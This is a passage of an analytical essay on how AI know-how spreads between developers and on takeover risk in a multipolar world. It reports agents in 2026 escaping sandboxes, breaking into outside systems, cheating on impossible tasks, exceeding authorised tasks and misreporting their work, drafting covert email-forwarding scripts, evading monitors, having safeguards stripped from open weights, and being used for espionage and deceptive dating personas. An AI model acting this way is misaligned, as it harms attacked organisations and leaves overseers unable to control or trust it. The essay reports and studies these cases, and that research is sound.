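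Another objection was that every holder would have superhuman advice. If attacking is plainly likely to end in disaster and a cooperative alternative exists, a well-designed agent will say so before it carries out the order. Such advice would prevent blunders, such as an attack based on a false alarm, but it would not help in a true prisoner's dilemma, where an honest adviser who cared only about the holder's payoff would recommend attacking. Advisers could help more by changing the game, for example by designing an agreement that no holder could break without the others detecting it in time. Herd places some hope in this, though he knows of no workable scheme.

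Readers also doubted that attackers have such an advantage. One thought that biotechnology came closest to Herd's picture and was much less convinced about other fields. The best reply comes from Eli Tyre, whose analysis Herd quotes in a footnote. Tyre thinks a pivotal act becomes necessary if wars between powerful AI systems come to be fought by means that favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that someone can develop and use cheaply or quietly. He expects both conditions to hold because of adverse selection, since attackers will choose the means of attack that suit them. An average across fields is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, make the same point about takeover, arguing that defence fails entirely if the attacker can win in a single field that is sufficient for takeover. They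 still consider the overall balance uncertain.

Tyre's reply shows that defenders must protect every field that could be decisive, but not that any such field is already lost. Herd commented on Barten and Martin's essay that their proposed defences would work against human-level systems but not really against superintelligent ones, so they would provide months to years of extra time. If he is right, the defences are useful only if somebody uses that time to stop the spread or reach an agreement.

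### How many holders could the world survive?

Herd concluded only after this discussion that the world might survive for a time with a handful of governments holding the know-how, and that it might last longer if their systems found ways of coordinating that no human has yet thought of. A small group with similar values might also act together to stop further spread. Their agents could, for example, monitor everybody, perhaps using encryption to protect people's privacy, though Herd does not know whether such a system is possible.

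He hopes the danger will become obvious to the first people who talk to a superhuman system and think about world politics. They would declare a worldwide moratorium on further development, promise to share the benefits so that other governments accept the moratorium, and enforce it with as little force as possible. Then they would use their obedient systems to work out how to build a system with good values, and hand power to it before somebody ruthless took over.

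Herd also changed his mind about what the first holders would do. He first argued that they probably would not stop others by force, but came to think the danger of spread was so obvious that they probably would try, even at considerable risk. This makes a world of fifty holders less likely, but only because a few people would have seized the power to prevent it, which would still worry anyone who fears a coup or a permanent dictatorship.

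Governments may keep the number of holders small by taking control of laboratories. In *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?*, Herd argues that governments need not build such systems to control them, because they still have a monopoly on force. A state that took charge of the laboratories on its territory would turn several holders into one. It could not do this to laboratories in a rival state, so the most likely result is the handful of governments that Herd thinks might survive for a while. These holders would have armies and, in some cases, nuclear weapons, which makes accidents between them less frequent but far more harmful.

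### When nobody ordered the attack

Herd's disaster requires a person to give the order, but Yudkowsky's does not, because he thinks developers are not on course to build systems that do what anyone wants. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that he would accept a powerful system with less than an even chance of killing a billion people, and that even this is more than current methods can deliver. On this view, every new builder adds another chance of a fatal failure. A careful laboratory cannot solve the problem by building a weak, safe system, because a less careful one will build a stronger system six months later. Yudkowsky's remedy is a pivotal act by the first group able to carry one out, though he thinks any system strong enough for that is itself dangerous.

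The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a conclusion close to Herd's, but with a misaligned system as the attacker. The opening post of his series on brain-like AI, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, describes the technical problem as one team trying to build one system without causing a catastrophe that nobody wanted, such as the system escaping and copying itself around the internet. Each new team that acquires the know-how has to solve this problem again. According to Herd, Byrnes focuses on an early, ruthless attack in which the system sets off a full nuclear war before anyone has properly secured society and its networks.

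Herd thinks this is less likely than his own scenario, because he expects instruction-following to work reasonably well and the first groups with such systems to avoid apocalyptic attacks. Their disagreement matters for the objections about deterrence. Threats against a government's cities and citizens may restrain it from attacking, but a misaligned system may not value either, and threats of revenge on its holder might not affect it. It would still need electricity and working computers, so a nuclear war would be a poor choice if it could not yet maintain its own machines.

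Agreements among holders also protect less against this kind of attacker. Five governments could sign a treaty, trust one another and keep every promise, and one of them could still lose control of an agent. The 1% in the arithmetic is here the chance that a holder's methods of control fail in a given year. That chance will differ between a leader with years of practice and a newcomer who copied only what was needed to make the agent capable.

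## Does knowledge of how to keep agents under control spread as well?

The spread of know-how would be less dangerous if newcomers learned to control agents as quickly as they learned to build them. But newcomers can only copy control methods that already exist, and in 2026 agents at the leading laboratories repeatedly exceeded their instructions, which suggests that even those laboratories lacked reliable methods.

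### How well the leaders control their agents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It meant the agents to work separately in sealed test environments, but they got out, shared discoveries with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of this to cheating, as agents that could not solve their tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

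OpenAI already had methods that might have prevented the breach. A team had noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related fault in July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI also had a monitor that reads agents' written reasoning, which it used on much of its other work but not on these tests. The company calculates that the monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. By OpenAI's own measurements in later tests, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get.

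Better procedures would not have removed the agents' tendency to misbehave. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, and OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of exercises that taught agents to work together. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

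The breach led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that in six of them Claude had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organizations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access. The oldest of the three models involved carried on after recognizing that its target was real. Another suspected that its target was real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped once it had evidence that the target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

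Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the agents were doing their assigned task and mostly thought the real systems were part of the exercise. It finds the newest model's behaviour encouraging but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The failures occurred in about one run in 23,500, so a developer who checked a few hundred runs would probably have found none.

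A newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, turned out to be harder to control, and in September the company shelved the release it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. An agent that pushes through obstacles gets more done, but some obstacles are deliberate limits. OpenAI had yet to investigate what caused the regression.

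Outside tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggest a similar trend. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran OpenAI models in simulated networks. GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorized attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. The standard safeguards were off, and the model may sometimes have inferred that the networks were simulated. But in some runs it continued after the testers told it that such targets were off limits.

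Fixing one fault may even introduce another. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The company suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, according to its statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026).

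Hindustan Times also cites a United Nations panel that defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI could stop its agents in July once it knew what they were doing, but it took about a week to find out. According to Mint's *Why is AI doing its own thing?*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, has recorded more than 1,600 reported cases this year of AI systems ignoring instructions, bypassing safeguards or otherwise acting against users' intentions. The count partly reflects how many people now use agents and report what goes wrong.

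### Failures that researchers can repair

Developers do much better with failures they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten such failures, including deception, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and testing them on a small open-weight model. The experimenters barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model and rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

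The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced researchers, 28 in total, had suggested methods for seven of the failures, and on those the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

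Chen and colleagues also used a weaker model to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released version, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. If this holds for later models, a developer might use each generation of agents to make the next one controllable.

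These repairs require a test that detects the failure. The July breach involved many agents influencing one another over several days, while most of the experiments used half an hour of training and short tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that harder failures may appear only in work that lasts for days, and they did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training. The automated researchers also needed a monitor, which caught them cheating in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

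Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about work that has no good test. They argue that even if no agent sabotages the research, it may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving the developer confident in a system that is not aligned. So today the leaders can mostly pass on repairs for known failures, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule out unknown ones.

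### What others can learn from the leaders

The repairs are easy to copy, and any follower that can build an agent can afford to copy them. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and training a small model with each method takes about 30 minutes on one specialized chip. An automated researcher costs roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

Warnings also spread quickly. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three of its own incidents a day later. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic had not noticed any of them before the review, and neither had the two affected organizations it reached.

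It is harder to learn why an agent misbehaved than to learn that it did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A competitor reading a published account can do none of this, so it can learn that agents cheated on impossible tasks without learning which part of its own training will produce the same habit.

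Applying the lessons also takes money and staff. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A group of ten people could read about this system and still lack the money and staff to run it.

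An incident in October shows that a published warning may achieve little. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, gave agents the impossible task of obtaining official answers to mathematical problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. Two months earlier, OpenAI had named persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as a cause of its own breach. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that about 40 agents targeted Epoch AI's live website and that they too set up a shared message board. The first incident occurred on 20 October, but the firm did not suspend its tests until 2 November. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the Google service's built-in safeguards switched on, though Epoch AI has not verified the model.

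### What a copy leaves behind

Some of a developer's control over an agent is in the model's weights, because training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The rest comes from monitors, filters and permissions that the developer adds around the model, and from its ability to ban customers who abuse the service. The hundredfold improvement that OpenAI measured came from software and instructions around the model. Someone who steals or downloads the weights does not get the protections outside them and has to build their own.

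Protections around a model can limit misuse while the developer still runs it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher outside the United States who used Claude for risky work on bird flu. Because Anthropic's filters block such work on its stronger models, the researcher used two of the weakest, which the company estimates gave mainly clerical help. This protection works only while nobody else offers an equally capable model without filters. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon match the capabilities its agents showed in July.

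Distilling a leader's outputs probably passes on obedience to instructions better than safeguards against misuse. In February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic stated that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, and in September it wrote that the safeguards that prevent misuse of Claude "do not transfer". A filter outside the model cannot pass into a copy, and the copy learns refusals only if the follower collects them, which it has little reason to do. But every useful answer the follower collects is also an example of following instructions.

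Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging others from copying its models, and a follower can add its own safeguards. But Anthropic also reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. A follower might therefore acquire a dangerous ability without intending to, and see no need for a safeguard against it.

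Holders of open weights can also remove the safeguards a model was released with. Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, and that developers cannot recall these models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note that earlier protections have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, half an hour of training could instil good behaviour, so the same amount could presumably undo it.

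There is some evidence on the other side. O'Brien and colleagues left dangerous biology out of the training data from the start. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it. The approach also suits specialized facts better than general skills. For example, a developer could hardly remove an agent's ability to attack software while keeping it good at repairing software.

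### Fewer accidents, more useful agents

People with bad aims can choose which control methods to adopt. A criminal would want several of the fixes that Chen and colleagues tested. Reducing reward hacking makes the agent actually do its job, and resistance to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads, makes it harder for defenders to hijack. The criminal would leave out the fix that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

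Today's agents already follow instructions well enough for serious misuse. One group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to automate much of its work against more than 20 organizations, and its human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. A China-based company used Claude to run over 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The company had told Claude never to reveal that the personas were automated, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Anthropic could ban both groups only because they were using its service rather than running their own copy of the weights.

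Whether spreading control knowledge does more good than harm depends partly on how many recipients have bad aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the knowledge cuts each recipient's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.2%, but raises the yearly chance that a recipient with bad aims carries out a serious attack from 5% to 50%. For every 1,000 recipients who would have had agents anyway, the effects are as follows:

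| Holders with bad aims | Accidents prevented per year | Extra attacks per year | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.45 | 7.55 fewer harmful events |
| 18 | 8 | 8.1 | Almost none |
| 100 | 8 | 45 | 37 more harmful events |

If an attack does as much harm as an accident, the knowledge is worth spreading until nearly 2% of its holders have bad aims. If an attack does twenty times as much harm, one such holder in 1,000 is enough to cancel the benefit. The benefit also shrinks if developers respond to safer methods by taking more risks.

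The share of actors with bad aims is hard to estimate because it depends on what counts as a bad aim. Few people are intent on destruction, but more than 2% of laboratories or governments might use a controllable agent to dominate a rival or their own citizens. Members of the public who seek out an agent without safeguards are also not a random sample of the public.

Sharing control methods can add risk when it reaches groups that would otherwise have no usable agent. A company may refuse to deploy an agent that misreports its work, and a general may refuse to arm one. If control methods persuade them to go ahead, any accidents that follow are new. With the same numbers, 1,000 new holders of whom one has bad aims would add two accidents and half an attack a year. Sharing control knowledge is therefore safest with developers who already have capable agents and will use them regardless.

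Some harmful aims also require more control over agents than others. A gang that steals data may not care if its agents damage a few extra companies, so it gains relatively little from better control. Someone planning a coup needs agents that stay loyal and discreet for months, so better control would remove one of the main obstacles.

As agents grow more powerful, preventing accidents becomes more valuable. The July breach harmed two companies, but a misaligned agent that nobody could stop might harm everyone. If such an accident is likely, a method that prevents it is worth sharing even with an unpleasant rival, provided the rival would build the agent anyway. Few accidents are left to prevent when agents already obey reliably, so further improvements mainly help holders do whatever they want.

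Developers can also choose which knowledge to share. Advice on sealing test environments, or on giving agents a safe way to abandon impossible tasks, prevents accidents and offers little to an attacker. Training methods that keep an agent following its instructions for a month are riskier to share, because they would help a secret police force about as much as a hospital.

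## By what routes does the know-how spread?

Rivals can learn more than a developer chooses to publish. They can read the leader's papers, download its weights, hire its engineers, steal its files, train a model on its model's answers, or simply hear that something works. An honest engineer who leaves the laboratory that built the month-long agent takes years of experience but no files, while a thief gets the files without the experience. Someone who reads about the agent in a newspaper learns only that such an agent is possible.

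### The news that something works

Rivals can learn from news of a breakthrough where to spend effort, even if the news doesn't describe the method. Suppose a project would cost a rival $100 million and bring in $500 million if it worked. If the rival gives it a 10% chance of working, the expected return is $50 million and the project is not worth starting. Then the leader shows that the idea works but doesn't reveal the method. The rival raises its estimate to 60%, which brings the expected return to $300 million, and starts the project at once.

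Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which Roger Bannister first ran in 1954 and a second runner matched within weeks. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Within seven months, a small academic team had come fairly close to reproducing it with RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design, such as its use of comparisons between related proteins. It did not know the exact architecture, the errors that DeepMind had trained the network to minimize, or the new training techniques. DeepMind published these details on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper.

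On proteins from a 2020 competition, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match the real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. It may also have used only half as much compute. The news and a rough sketch were therefore enough for the team to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the details it lacked probably explain part of the ten-point gap.

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Within months, several other laboratories had reasoning models, some of which took several times less compute to train. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed about two weeks to reproduce the technique.

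These cases probably exaggerate the effect of news alone. OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer than the dates suggest. Some rivals may already have been working on similar ideas. Rivals could also learn from o1's answers once OpenAI had put it on sale.

A company can hardly keep this kind of information from rivals while selling the product. Szilard faced a similar problem in Bostrom's story.

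### Papers and open weights

Published papers pass on only part of a method. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described how it had used reinforcement learning to build a reasoning model. It released the model's weights but not the training data, so groups that wanted to repeat the work had to collect their own training problems. They also had to find settings that worked, because papers tend to leave out most failed attempts.

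*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the results of many groups that tried to reproduce R1. The released weights seem to have helped at least as much as DeepSeek's paper. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a mid-sized base model, the model scored 47% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. Another group started from a model of the same size that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers, and reached 79.7%, almost equal to the full R1. But its starting model already scored 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's figures, so the group's own training added about seven points.

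Such downloads are common. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Most of these are presumably small adaptations, and their makers still depend on Alibaba for the next Qwen model. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps the strongest ones closed.

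Publication helps leaders as well as followers. The large American laboratories read the academic literature and can adopt what they find in open models, and they often have more compute to put it to use.

### People who change employer

Tacit knowledge spreads mainly when people change jobs and when researchers gossip. The law does little to prevent this. Abiri (2025) explains in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that contracts and trade-secret law may stop employees from disclosing particular secrets, but not from using their general skill and experience in a new job. An engineer who joined a rival laboratory could not lawfully hand over a former employer's training code, but might steer new colleagues away from an unpromising approach without telling them why.

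An employee who leaves a laboratory, however, takes only part of what it knows. The data, software and chips stay behind, and so do the colleagues who understand other parts of the system. A rival that hires an expert in reinforcement learning may still lack anyone who can build good training tasks.

Abiri argues that high staff turnover spreads insights quickly between countries as well as companies, and notes that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. But according to Epoch AI, the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, probably in part because of pay. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Job moves may therefore spread know-how faster among American companies than from America to China. They also bring talent from smaller laboratories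 to the leading ones.

### Theft and leaks

Theft and leaks can transfer anything that exists as a file. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online, and other developers soon built a family of models on them. The same year, an intruder at OpenAI obtained internal details of how the company develops its AI. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked code. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, attributes the exposure of about 500,000 lines to a packaging error.

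The code was the scaffolding for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and did not include model weights. A competitor could study how Anthropic connects a model to its tools, but would still need a capable model. Leaked weights can be used immediately, while internal documents help only a group with the people and chips to apply them. Outsiders cannot tell how common theft is, because thieves rarely disclose it and some victims never detect it.

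### How distillation works

A follower that can use the leader's model can learn from it without stealing anything from the leader's computers. The follower first writes questions that exercise the skills it wants, such as repairing software or solving equations, often in tens of thousands of variations. It gives these to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and asks for the working as well as the answer. It then throws away bad examples, which it can find by checking mathematical answers against known solutions, running code to see whether it works, and having a model grade the rest.

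Finally, the follower trains its own model, the student, on what remains. The student reads a question and predicts the teacher's response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If the question is *x* and the response consists of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces the sum

−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − … − log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher actually wrote. If the student gave the right token a probability of 1%, that term is large, and the training program changes the weights a good deal. If it gave 99%, the term is close to zero and little changes. Over many examples the student comes to write solutions in the teacher's manner. Strictly speaking, distillation first meant copying the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but outsiders normally see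 only the tokens it chose.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026 carried by The Straits Times, describes an early example. Two years earlier, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to train a Qwen model further.

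Distillation takes relatively little compute because the leader has already done the search for solutions that work. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. A developer using reinforcement learning has to run about 1,000 attempts to find one success to reward. After enough training, the model solves such problems on the first try, and a follower can get a solution from it with a single query. The follower's model also learns more from each example. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model gets one score at the end of a long attempt, whereas a model trained on a written solution of 5,000 tokens gets feedback on each token.

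The saving has grown as the leading firms have used more reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now spend more than half their computing resources on techniques related to it, up from 5% in early 2024.

Experiments support this explanation. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), researchers trained a Qwen base model on only 920 examples from a stronger reasoning model. It consistently beat versions of the same base model trained by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems. The researchers acknowledge that the counts of examples and problems are not directly comparable, since each example includes the stronger model's work. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, appear to describe the same experiment and attribute the gain to more flexible reasoning. The model trained on the examples more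 often tried several approaches and kept track of its progress.

Distillation can also give a student model abilities that it would not have gained through its own reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares small models by the share of problems they solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning mostly made a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Distillation let a model solve problems that its base model had missed even with many attempts. But the comparison used a small model from early 2025, and leading developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

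Hindustan Times cites a July 2026 study of a small model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This is good evidence that training on a stronger model's outputs works, but DeepSeek was copying its own model, so the result does not show what any Chinese firm gained from an American firm.

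A follower may need fewer examples if the examples are better. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that student models trained on 100,000 solutions from a model called Ring outscored those trained on 800,000 from DeepSeek, by 5.8 points in one case and 4.5 in the other. Ring's developers were assessing their own product, but if they are right, the number of answers a follower has collected is a poor measure of how much it has learned.

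### What the student does not learn

When a model is trained on another model's answers, a smaller model gains less of the original's ability. Epoch AI's figures show this for R1 and models trained on its answers, which were tested on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters in use for each token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
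| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

A student model can score well on familiar tests and still be weak elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) tested the largest of these students on medical codes, which run from broad categories to specific procedures. The student beat its base model but did worse than an ordinary chat version of the same model, which had not learned from R1. In 40 wrong answers the researchers examined, the student often stopped at a broad category or skipped the search through the codes, while R1 worked down level by level. The student also imitated R1's apparent self-correction but had not learned to abandon a mistake.

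Copied answers also contain little of the leader's know-how. They show what a good solution looks like, but not how the leader invented the tasks, scored them or kept the training stable. Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can explain why followers' models reason well in many settings, since that usually takes large-scale trial and error of their own. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

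A follower can also get some of the missing know-how by using a leader's model for engineering work. Anthropic writes that Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement-learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks, and to advance its research on model design. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had Claude write tasks, provide solutions and filter training data. SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. A follower that gets this help may learn to run its own reinforcement learning, which it could also use for its next model. As agents get better at AI research, developers that sell access to them will also be selling some of the know-how that went into building them.

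### How much Chinese firms have collected

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The prompts were mainly about coding, tool use and the reasoning that agents need. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

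A larger figure has circulated since September. Hindustan Times reports that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Anthropic's September report gives a minimum for each firm but no total.

| Firm | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
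| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them by Alibaba. The periods differ too much for the table to serve as a ranking. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, compared with about 250,000 for Moonshot.

Not every exchange with Claude becomes a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. The two companies saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but may have used others only to answer customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

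Even so, the volume is large compared with what distillation requires. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. It estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude before February, assuming ten million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times DeepSeek's total, though the length of an exchange is a guess.

All these counts come from Anthropic. SCSP, an American think tank, is worried about distillation, but its October report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, describes Anthropic's earlier figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders would need the same records to check its conclusions.

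OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, in a 12 February memo to a congressional committee quoted by TechInformed. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had found ways around its access restrictions.

The US government went further in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They add that DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained through distillation.

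At least one detail in the advisory is doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later updates of the two DeepSeek models. Otherwise, they have combined evidence from different periods.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. In one paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In another, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had an OpenAI model plan how several agents should divide up a programming problem,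 and used the plans to train a smaller model.

These documents are harder to dismiss than an American company's accusation because the researchers wrote them. They show that the practice is common, but not that it involved fake accounts or explains the quality of China's best models. They may also understate the extent of the practice. The Jamestown Foundation, writing about Chinese military research on distillation, notes that the papers describe experiments on American models from 2023 and 2024, and that Chinese organizations have strong reasons to conceal more recent work.

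### How much distillation explains

Chinese officials do not deny that their companies use distillation. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended it as a standard technique of AI development, according to Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate, and American laboratories routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling another company's models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and the accounts Anthropic describes relied on false identities and stolen payment details.

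American companies learn from Chinese models too. Semafor reports that CTGT, which studies the inner workings of AI models, used answers from DeepSeek's V4 Flash to build a new model as part of research on undoing Chinese censorship. Epoch AI mentions unconfirmed suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's.

The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic sells access to the models that others copy, and it has long supported limits on chip exports to China. It argues that distillation is a further reason for such limits, because collecting outputs on this scale and training on them both take advanced chips. Anthropic is also open to a charge of double standards, since it paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). None of this makes the counts false, but it is a reason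 to be more cautious about Anthropic's account of their importance than about the counts themselves.

The evidence on how much distillation matters is much thinner. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calls the Chinese laboratories' gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company cannot quantify them precisely. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, also crediting advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP also recognizes real Chinese engineering gains, and notes that test scores alone cannot separate them from the effects of copying.

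China has the talent to make much of this progress itself. Hindustan Times reports that more than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many of them work in America. The newspaper cites an estimate that China's lag would almost double without distillation. Even on that estimate, Chinese laboratories could follow the leaders without copying them, though more slowly.

Some Chinese models resemble American ones in their wording or introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this does not prove that their developers deliberately distilled the American models. The internet is full of text that American chatbots wrote, and any developer who trains on web pages will pick some of it up.

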